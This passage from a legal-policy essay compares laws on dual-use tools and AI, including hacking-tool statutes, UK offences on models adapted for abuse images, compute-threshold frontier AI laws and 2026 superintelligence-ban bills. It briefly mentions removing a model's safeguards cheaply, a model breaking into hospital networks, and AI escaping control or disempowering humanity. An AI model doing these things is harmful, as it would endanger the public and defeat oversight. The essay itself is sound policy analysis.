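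One of the first people charged under subsection (b) was Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut. While clearing out a laboratory freezer in 2001, he had kept tissue from a cow that had died of anthrax. He avoided a trial by agreeing to community service. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo who used harmless bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. Police had noticed his laboratory equipment when they came to his house after his wife died. A grand jury indicted him for mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria from a geneticist, but not for any weapons offence, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. An exemption for research could not spare Kurtz four years of legal trouble, because investigators had to establish his purpose before they could know that the exemption covered him.

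A definition based on purpose can also cover far more than legislators intended. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, spread two irritant chemicals on the car door, letterbox and door handle of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Read literally, the statute covered her conduct, because she had toxic chemicals and no peaceful purpose. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the conviction, reasoning that Congress would have said clearly if it had meant a law about chemical warfare to cover poisoning in general. A drafter who defines a weapon by its user's purpose should therefore also state how serious the harm must be.

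### Hacking tools in Britain

Security consultants test their clients' networks with the same scanners and password crackers that criminals use, and they can do so only if somebody writes and distributes those tools. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime tried to protect this work. It requires states to punish the making and supply of programs "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, but only where the accused intends such a crime, and it excludes authorised testing.

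In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, applies to any "article", including any program or electronic data, regardless of what it was designed for. A person commits an offence by making, adapting, supplying or obtaining an article if he intends it to be used for unauthorised access or another of the Act's main offences. The maximum sentence is two years. The prosecution has to prove the intention, so a consultant who writes a password cracker for her clients' lawful use does not commit this offence.

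Researchers objected mainly to subsection (2), which makes it a crime to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for one of those offences. Anyone who posts a good network scanner on a public website knows that some criminals will download it. The Act does not specify whether "likely" refers to a particular recipient or to anybody, and on the wider reading the author of almost any popular security tool is guilty.

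The Crown Prosecution Service responded with guidance, in which it reminds prosecutors that a legitimate security industry makes such articles. It tells them to consider whether the maker developed the article solely for crime, whether legitimate sellers offer it widely, and how many people use it lawfully. These are sensible questions, but guidance does not bind a judge, and prosecutors can rewrite it without asking Parliament. The questions also favour established products, because a tool that a student posted yesterday has no lawful users yet.

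In practice, prosecutors have pursued people who deliberately helped criminals. Goncalo Esteves, for example, sold software that hid malicious programs from antivirus products and ran a website where customers could check that it worked. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to two years in prison in 2018. There appears to be no reported case in which prosecutors used section 3A against a genuine researcher. The offence of unauthorised access has been a greater risk to researchers. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated to a charity website, came to suspect it was fraudulent and tested it. A London court fined him in 2005.

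### Hacking tools in Germany

Germany instead made the program's purpose part of the offence. Section 202c of its Criminal Code, in force since August 2007, punishes anyone who, in preparation for spying on or intercepting data, makes, obtains, sells or distributes "computer programs whose purpose is the commission of such an act". The maximum sentence was one year in prison and is now two.

A program's only purposes are those of the people who write and use it, so security researchers feared that a prosecutor would treat intrusion as the purpose of any program capable of it. Some took their tools off German websites, and the developers of KisMAC, a program for examining wireless networks, moved the project out of the country. Others tried to force a decision. Jürgen Seeger, editor of the computer magazine *iX*, reported himself to prosecutors in Hanover in 2008 because the magazine had distributed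 a disc of security tools. They declined to prosecute him.

Three people challenged section 202c in the Federal Constitutional Court: the head of a security firm, a lecturer who gave such tools to his students, and an ordinary user of them. In May 2009 a three-judge chamber refused to hear their complaints because the section, properly interpreted, did not put any of them at risk. The judges held that a program falls within section 202c only if someone wrote or modified it intending it to be used for such crimes. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not enough. The intention must also show outwardly, in the program's construction or in marketing that plainly aims at illegal use.

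The security firm also collected malware that criminals had written to commit crimes, so the section did cover it. The judges found that the firm lacked the mental element the section requires, because it used the malware to test systems with their owners' permission and so was not preparing an offence.

This reading protects researchers better than British prosecutors' guidance does, because it rests on the meaning of the statute. But it also means that a criminal who downloads an ordinary dual-use scanner to prepare a crime does not break section 202c, although he breaks other laws once he uses it. The access offence still puts researchers at risk, as it does in Britain. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 under section 202a. He had found an unprotected password in a company's software, used it to look at a customer database, and then reported the flaw.

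### Models adapted to make abuse images

British law already banned creating or possessing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but it did not ban owning a model specially trained to produce them. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders take an ordinary image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, discovered one web page linking to models of 128 named victims.

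Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing that somebody has made or adapted for that use. The next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence covers a file of model weights whether or not the file is speech or tangible property. The maximum sentence is five years.

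The mental element depends on the act. Someone who makes or adapts a model commits the offence only if they do so "for use" in creating the images. This seems to require that purpose, though the Act does not specify whose purpose counts. Possessing or supplying the model is an offence even without that purpose, but the accused has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. Someone who only possessed the model also has a defence if they prove that they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

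The accused must also prove that they had a lawful purpose. The Act provides defences for the intelligence agencies, for the media regulator Ofcom and people who help it with online safety, and for anyone who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. It has no general defence for research. An academic who built a detector of abuse images could argue that she was preventing crime, but one who studied such a model to understand how image generators learn might have no defence. The defence for possessing text is broader. The Act extends an older offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to guides on generating abuse images, and a person accused of that offence has a defence if they prove any legitimate reason for having the document.

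A website that hosts other people's files is not guilty if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out. This protects the public repositories where researchers share models, without requiring them to inspect every file in advance.

By late August 2026 ministers had not brought the offence into force, so nobody could yet have prosecuted a researcher under it.

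### Permission to test

Developers faced a separate problem when testing whether their models could produce abuse images, because a successful test would create an illegal image. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology acknowledged in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that criminal liability meant developers "can't carry out safety testing".

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they investigate whether somebody has adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether an ordinary technology could be used to create it. The defence can extend to many offences, including those on indecent photographs, extreme pornography and the new image generators. Ministers may attach conditions, charge fees, withdraw an authorisation, and make breaking a condition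 a crime punishable with a fine. The government has named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers.

The scheme is a licence, so a company that has permission knows before it starts that its work is lawful, whereas Kurtz had to wait for investigators to believe him. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations and authorise somebody. A doctoral student or a critic of the industry may find it much harder to get authorised than a large developer does. Most people will accept that for abuse images, since few scientists need to produce them. The same scheme for hacking or biology would let a minister decide who may study a large part of computer security or medicine.

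### An ability that nobody designed

This leaves open what to do about a model that its developer trained to write software and that turns out to be able to break into hospital computer systems. In its factsheet, the government promises that the image-generator offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because it is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. The wording supports that promise reasonably well. A general image model may be able to produce abuse images, but the person who made it for that use is whoever retrained it, not the original developer. The offence therefore gives a developer who has been careless about safeguards no reason to improve them.

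The weakness became obvious in January 2026. The Independent's *What to know about UK legal changes* reported that people had used Grok, xAI's general-purpose chatbot, to produce thousands of images that "undressed" women and children. The UK government promised to outlaw tools designed to make intimate images without consent, but a law limited to such tools would be of doubtful use against a chatbot that also writes emails and answers questions.

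Parliament eventually went a little further. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would consider that the developer made or supplied it for that use, so her own account of her purpose is not decisive. She has a defence if she proves that she took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it to make images without the subject's consent. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and possession alone is not an offence.

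A jury could take into account how a company advertised its model, or whether it offered a special mode for sexual content. The company would have to show what safeguards it had built if the jury decided that one use of a general product was enough, but not if it decided that a general product was not "for" any such use. No court seems to have ruled on this yet. The Internet Watch Foundation found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports renewed calls for stronger safeguards and regulation.

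The German approach is the least suited to abilities that a model acquires by accident. The Constitutional Court excluded programs that are merely suitable for crime, and that would include a model that became skilled at intrusion without anyone intending it. A statute on superintelligence with the same test would not cover any system that its builders had intended to be safer.

A legislature could apply the test in the old biological rule, section 175(b), to dangerous AI models. The test depends on whether the person who now has an agent can justify having that type in that quantity, regardless of who made it dangerous, so it covers agents that nobody designed, such as anthrax. The owner of a general-purpose model can always point to a peaceful use, such as translating letters, so the drafter should require a justification for the dangerous ability and not for the model as a whole. A clinic's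 need to treat patients does not justify keeping a kilogram of toxin. Similarly, a need for translation does not justify having a model that can break into hospitals if a version without that ability would translate just as well.

Developers cannot yet reliably remove one ability from a model while leaving the others intact, so a safer version may not exist. A model's dangerous abilities are also harder to detect than a kilogram of toxin, because they come to light only when somebody tests the model, sometimes months after its release. A law that punished possession without proof that the owner knew of the ability would therefore catch people who had downloaded the model only to translate text.

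### The releaser and the builder

Suppose the developer from Pittsburgh moves to Manchester and posts her hospital model there. She does not intend a crime, so the main part of section 3A does not cover her, but subsection (2) might. Her own paper reports that the model can enter hospital networks without human help, and she knows that thousands of strangers will download it. If "likely" means likely to be misused by somebody, her careful testing is the prosecution's best evidence, and she would have been safer testing nothing. If it means likely to be misused by the person who receives the file, she is guilty only if she sends it to someone she believes is probably a criminal. The narrower reading is better for research, and a drafter should write it into the statute. In Berlin she would have little to fear from section 202c on either reading.

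A rule modelled on section 175(b) would affect the people who download her model more than her, because that subsection punishes possession, not supply. The hospital's security staff could justify having the weights, but a teenager who was merely curious about them could avoid prosecution only if a prosecutor accepted curiosity as bona fide research. A legislature that wanted to cover the release itself would have to forbid her to supply the weights to anyone who lacked a justification, which she could not check for anonymous downloads. That would in effect ban open release of the model, though she could still share it with scientists she had identified.

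Someone building a superintelligence, by contrast, usually has a peaceful purpose, such as curing diseases or making a profit. A ban on building superintelligence "for use as a weapon" would exempt nearly every company that might build one, even though supporters of a ban fear an accident at least as much as an attack. An offence of making a system "for use as" a superintelligence would cover a builder who had announced that aim, but not one who trained a slightly larger model each year and insisted that he was only improving a product.

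The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter rule for a few substances, such as nerve agents, that have hardly any peaceful use. A country may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and even then no more than one tonne in total. It must also declare the places that make more than very small amounts. A legislature that considered superintelligence as dangerous as nerve gas could copy this rule and forbid anyone to build it outside a few inspected laboratories, whatever their reasons. It would then need a limit that inspectors could check before the system was finished, and the closest equivalent to the one-tonne limit is a cap on the amount of computation used in training.

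## Laws on frontier AI developers and open release

A cap on computation is easier to enforce than a ban on a capability, because a developer has to obtain the chips and electricity before there is a model to test. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that use the number of operations in training to decide which developers must publish safety plans, test their models or report accidents. None of these laws bans a system for being too capable.

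### Counting operations

A compute threshold is a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers usually estimate the number with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The computer first runs the text through the model to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

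Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10<sup>11</sup>) on 10 trillion tokens of text (10<sup>13</sup>) takes about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, operations. That is below both the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in the American state laws. With the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold and about 170 trillion to reach the American one. Llama 3.1, which Meta released openly in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Its training took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

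A compute threshold avoids most of the vagueness of a phrase like "research that could contribute to superintelligence", because a developer can calculate how much compute she will use before she starts. It also leaves almost everyone who only studies AI unaffected. A modern AI chip might perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take nearly 70 million chip-hours. At two dollars an hour, that is about $140 million, far more than most university departments could spend on one experiment.

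The threshold's weakness is that operations are only a rough guide to what a model can do. The researcher's method cuts the cost of training by 80%. If the saving is all in computation, a model that used to need 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations now needs 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the American laws no longer cover its developer, even though the model is just as capable. Her paper, which no compute threshold restricts, therefore makes all of them less effective.

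Legislators can add a performance test to a compute threshold. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, an early version of SB 1047, the state's first bill on the subject, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and also models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well. The performance test would have covered equally capable models trained with less compute, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it to know whether the law applied, and the legislature dropped the test from the bill.

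### SB 1047 and open release

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The version the California Legislature passed in August, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

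Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. It is stricter than a recklessness rule that requires awareness of the risk, because a developer can be careless about a risk she never noticed. But SB 1047 created civil rather than criminal liability. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum for a first violation was $10 million. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that a developer who failed to take reasonable care without causing serious harm faced only a court order to comply.

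Opponents, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, argued that the bill would in practice end the open release of powerful models. They said a developer cannot switch off a model that strangers have already downloaded, so a duty to be able to shut it down seemed impossible to meet. They also argued that no prudent company would publish a model's weights if it could be held liable for an attack by a stranger who had retrained the model.

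Wiener replied that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer still controlled, and he amended the bill to make this clear. The final text defines a full shutdown as stopping the training run and any model or derivative "controlled by a developer", so the duty did not cover copies on other people's computers.

The bill was less clear about retrained models. Anyone who retrained a covered model using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties for it. With less retraining, the result was meant to remain a "derivative", for which the original developer still had to take reasonable care. But the definition of a retrained derivative also required the retraining to cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it covered someone else's $11 million project but not a $500 project to remove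 a model's safeguards, which was the case that worried both sides most. A court might have corrected the error, or might have held the original developer responsible anyway on the ground that its model had "materially enabled" the harm.

Another clause did restrict open release. It barred a developer from making a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. The clause applied equally to open and closed models, but its effects differed. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and block customers, which may bring the risk down to a reasonable level, but it permanently loses both safeguards if it publishes the weights. It would therefore have been lawful to sell some models as an online service but unlawful to publish their weights.

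The claim that SB 1047 banned open publishing was therefore wrong for nearly all models, though probably right for a few very dangerous ones. Even Llama 3.1 fell below the bill's threshold. The bill did not restrict papers or training code. It also excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been liable for a model that repeated a chemistry textbook. But opponents had reason to worry about uncertainty, because after a disaster a jury would have decided what risk had been reasonable beforehand.

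Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

### The three state laws

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of it. SB 53 requires developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risk and penalises the largest ones if they don't do what they said they would. It has no general duty of care, no shutdown rule and no bar on releasing a risky model.

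New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model it had found to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill that December. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, which brought the law close to California's and removed the ban on release. The amendments also reduced the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

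Illinois became the third state with a law on frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its main addition to the earlier state laws is a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The table compares California's and New York's laws with the engrossed Illinois bill, the version that one chamber sent to the other.

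| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million annual revenue, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
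| Filing before developing or deploying | None | Large developers, renewed every two years | Large developers, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| University exemption | None | Academic research at accredited New York institutions | None |

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every developer of a covered model to publish a short transparency report when it deploys the model, giving the release date, intended uses and similar facts. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also publish and follow a framework describing how they test for dangerous capabilities and protect unreleased weights. The state can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own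 framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little. To limit this, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California requires only a description of their approach.

All three laws treat open release as deployment, because they define deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy. Sharing a model mainly so that the recipient can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds research to that exception. A company therefore does not have to publish a report when it shares unreleased weights with a university team studying them, although in California and New York the team's work has to count as evaluation or development.

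Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers under the New York law. California defines a frontier developer in the same way, as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to train a covered model. A student who retrains a downloaded model on a few chips does not inherit its original developer's duties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York dropped a provision on distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Dropping it protects many small laboratories, but a distilled model may keep some of the abilities that made the larger one dangerous.

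New York's university exemption matters because a large university can easily have more than $500 million in revenue. Without it, a university that trained a model above the threshold would be a "large" developer, like a technology company. The exemption covers the state's own accredited colleges and universities, but only "to the extent" they engage in academic research, so a university that sold access to its model would probably lose the exemption for that service. Independent research charities have no exemption. In California, the cost of computing keeps universities outside the law. The Illinois text exempts no universities by name, but its definition of a "person" lists private bodies and "any other nongovernmental organization", which may leave out a state university.

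None of the three laws counts the risk from information a model provides if that information is publicly available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This excludes the risk from a model summarising a library book, but a developer cannot excuse a dangerous model by showing that someone else's model gives the same answers. By contrast, the January 2025 export rule exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open ones. The state laws' approach prevents one careless release from lowering the standard for every developer, but it also requires developers to assess a risk that their own model may hardly increase.

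Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because developers offer their most advanced models in all three states. The laws give the public more information about models, but none of them lets an official stop a release because a model is too dangerous.

### The European exemptions

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has wider exemptions for research and a lower compute threshold. It does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also generally does not cover research, testing or development before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university team may therefore build and experiment on a model to study deception under the exemption. The exemption would no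 longer apply if a hospital started using the model on patients, because research would no longer be its sole purpose.

A separate exemption covers open-source releases of general-purpose models. To qualify, developers must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and share it. They then do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption makes sense because anyone can inspect an open model, but the summary is still useful because weights reveal little about the data used to train them.

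The open-source exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is one of them. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk. The worked example, at 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, would normally keep the exemption, while Llama 3.1 would be presumed to lose it. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

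Some of these duties are hard to apply to an open model. Nobody can protect weights from theft once they are free to download, so the Commission's voluntary code of practice stops applying its security measures when a developer publishes the weights. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but an order would not retrieve copies already downloaded. The Act therefore gives developers a strong reason to test a model before releasing it, even though it does not require them to get permission.

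European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat someone who retrains a model as its provider if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. SB 1047 instead set a fixed number of operations. The European threshold adjusts to the size of the model, but a person who retrains someone else's model may not know how much computation the original took.

### Disclosure as compelled speech

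None of these laws bars researchers from speaking, but the state laws require companies to publish information they might prefer to withhold, and the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. The rule most favourable to the states comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. Requirements to disclose a model's release date and supported languages should easily meet this test.

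Requiring a summary of catastrophic risks is harder to defend, because whether a model might escape its developer's control is partly a matter of opinion. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled against similar requirements twice in 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* it held that the state probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* it held that requiring companies to report on how their online services might harm children was probably unconstitutional.

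California can argue that SB 53 is different because each company chooses its own methods and thresholds, and the subject is the safety of its own product. That argument is fairly good for test results, but weaker for a company that thinks catastrophic risk is a fantasy and doesn't want to publish a document organised around it. A state could reduce the problem by requiring only facts, such as which tests a company ran and their results. Having companies send the reports privately to an agency might not solve it, because the *NetChoice* decision also concerned reports that companies gave to the state on request.

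Elon Musk's company xAI brought the best-known challenge of this kind in April 2026, when it sued Colorado over a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. The law required developers of systems used in decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, tell their customers about the risks, and publish a statement on how they managed those risks. xAI argued that the law compelled it to speak on a contested political subject and to shape its chatbot's answers to fit the state's views. It pointed out that the law did not count efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination as discrimination. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May, before a judge ruled on these arguments.

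The Colorado law was easier to challenge than SB 53, which does not prescribe anything about a model's opinions. The Colorado law combined disclosure with a duty that could affect what a model said, and its exception for diversity let xAI argue that the law favored certain viewpoints. In March 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request for an early order blocking a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. But that ruling was preliminary, and no appeals court has yet decided how far a state may go in requiring AI developers to write about the dangers of their work.

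SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban resembles fraud law, and it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Legislators would still be wise to limit it to factual claims, so that it covers a company that deceives the public by inventing a test result but not a company scientist who writes that the danger is exaggerated and may turn out to be wrong.

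### Federal proposals short of a ban

President Trump's administration has opposed the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order that suggested several ways to challenge them, including action by the Federal Trade Commission. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so lasting preemption (federal law overriding state law) would normally have to come from Congress. A federal draft of June 2026 proposed such preemption. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode the three state laws without replacing them, developers would be free of the disclosure duties, but researchers would gain almost nothing, because the state laws do not restrict them.

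Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wants Congress to impose duties of its own. It has produced a draft bill, and on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarise them:

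1. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors.
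5. The government could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose abilities had passed set limits if its safeguards had not kept up.

Federal law would set a minimum, states could be stricter, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused even if they followed the rules. Amodei rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". According to InfoCom, Anthropic itself plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days, and has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend).

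These proposals go much further than the state laws, because officials could refuse permission. The most unusual is the waiting period, which restricts a research activity directly, but only by limiting what a company may do with a particular model. Its engineers could still discuss or publish any idea during the 60 days. The waiting period would be hard to combine with open release. If a company posted the weights on the first day, its competitors could start using them in their own research while the company had to wait. The law would have to delay the release as well, or extend the wait to everyone who downloaded the model.

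Because courts might treat model weights as speech, a power to block releases would need the same procedural safeguards as a licence to train. The statute would also have to define the "set limits", preferably by what a model can do to a computer network rather than by the text it produces.

The Trump administration has been approving releases informally. This is quicker than passing a law, but it protects developers less than a licence would, because they may have no published standard to meet and no formal refusal to challenge. In the 1960s, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a similar kind of informal pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban anything, but distributors stopped selling the books, and the Court held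 that the scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The Court confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may persuade private companies but not coerce them into suppressing speech. A developer who volunteers her model for testing therefore has little to complain about, but one who is told that her government contracts depend on approval has a much better case, provided that releasing the model counts as speech.

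Congress may not resolve any of this soon. The Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but they would need about 290 and 67 votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks the threat of a veto should push the new Congress towards lighter regulation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, also thinks the White House may be unreceptive. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, while Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, thinks they do too little. Lau and colleagues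 think the states may move faster than Congress.

### The researcher and the releaser

The researcher can publish her method under every law and proposal described here. Her university has not trained a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so no state treats it as a frontier developer, and the European Act exempts a model she builds only for research. If she joined a large AI company, she could still publish, but she would have to be careful what she said about the company's models. The company might have to report an accident in her experiments, and under Amodei's proposals she might have to wait two or three months before using its newest model. Without censoring her results, that wait could delay them considerably.

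The legal duties of someone who releases a model depend on how much computation she used to train it, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. Suppose she releases an open-source model that can break into hospital networks without human help, and she trained it with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The three state laws do not apply to her. In Europe she would probably keep the open-source exemption unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk.

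If she had used 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations instead, she would have to publish a transparency report in California, and from 2027 in New York and Illinois. With revenue below $500 million, she would not need a safety framework or face the civil penalties for missing or false reports. She could report that the model can break into hospitals' computer systems and then post the weights without violating these laws. SB 1047 would probably have forbidden the release if her training had also cost more than $100 million. Amodei's proposals would let the government block it. Both would leave her free to publish her paper, so a legislature can restrict dangerous releases without restricting the research behind them, if it can recognise the dangerous models in time.

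## The 2026 bills to prohibit superintelligence

The sponsors of the two bills to ban superintelligence doubt that anyone will recognise dangerous models in time. Both bills therefore restrict precursors as well as superintelligence itself, and the restrictions on precursors affect research most.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House of Representatives. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, wrote the British bill and advised on the American one, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

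Neither bill is likely to pass. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the American bill was unlikely to become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that private members' bills in Britain very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. But later drafters are likely to borrow from both bills, and Casar has already suggested doing so.

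### Superintelligence in the American bill

In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that shows, or could "easily be modified to exhibit", capabilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their definition also covered AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The press release of 23 September, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes the first kind more narrowly, as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains".

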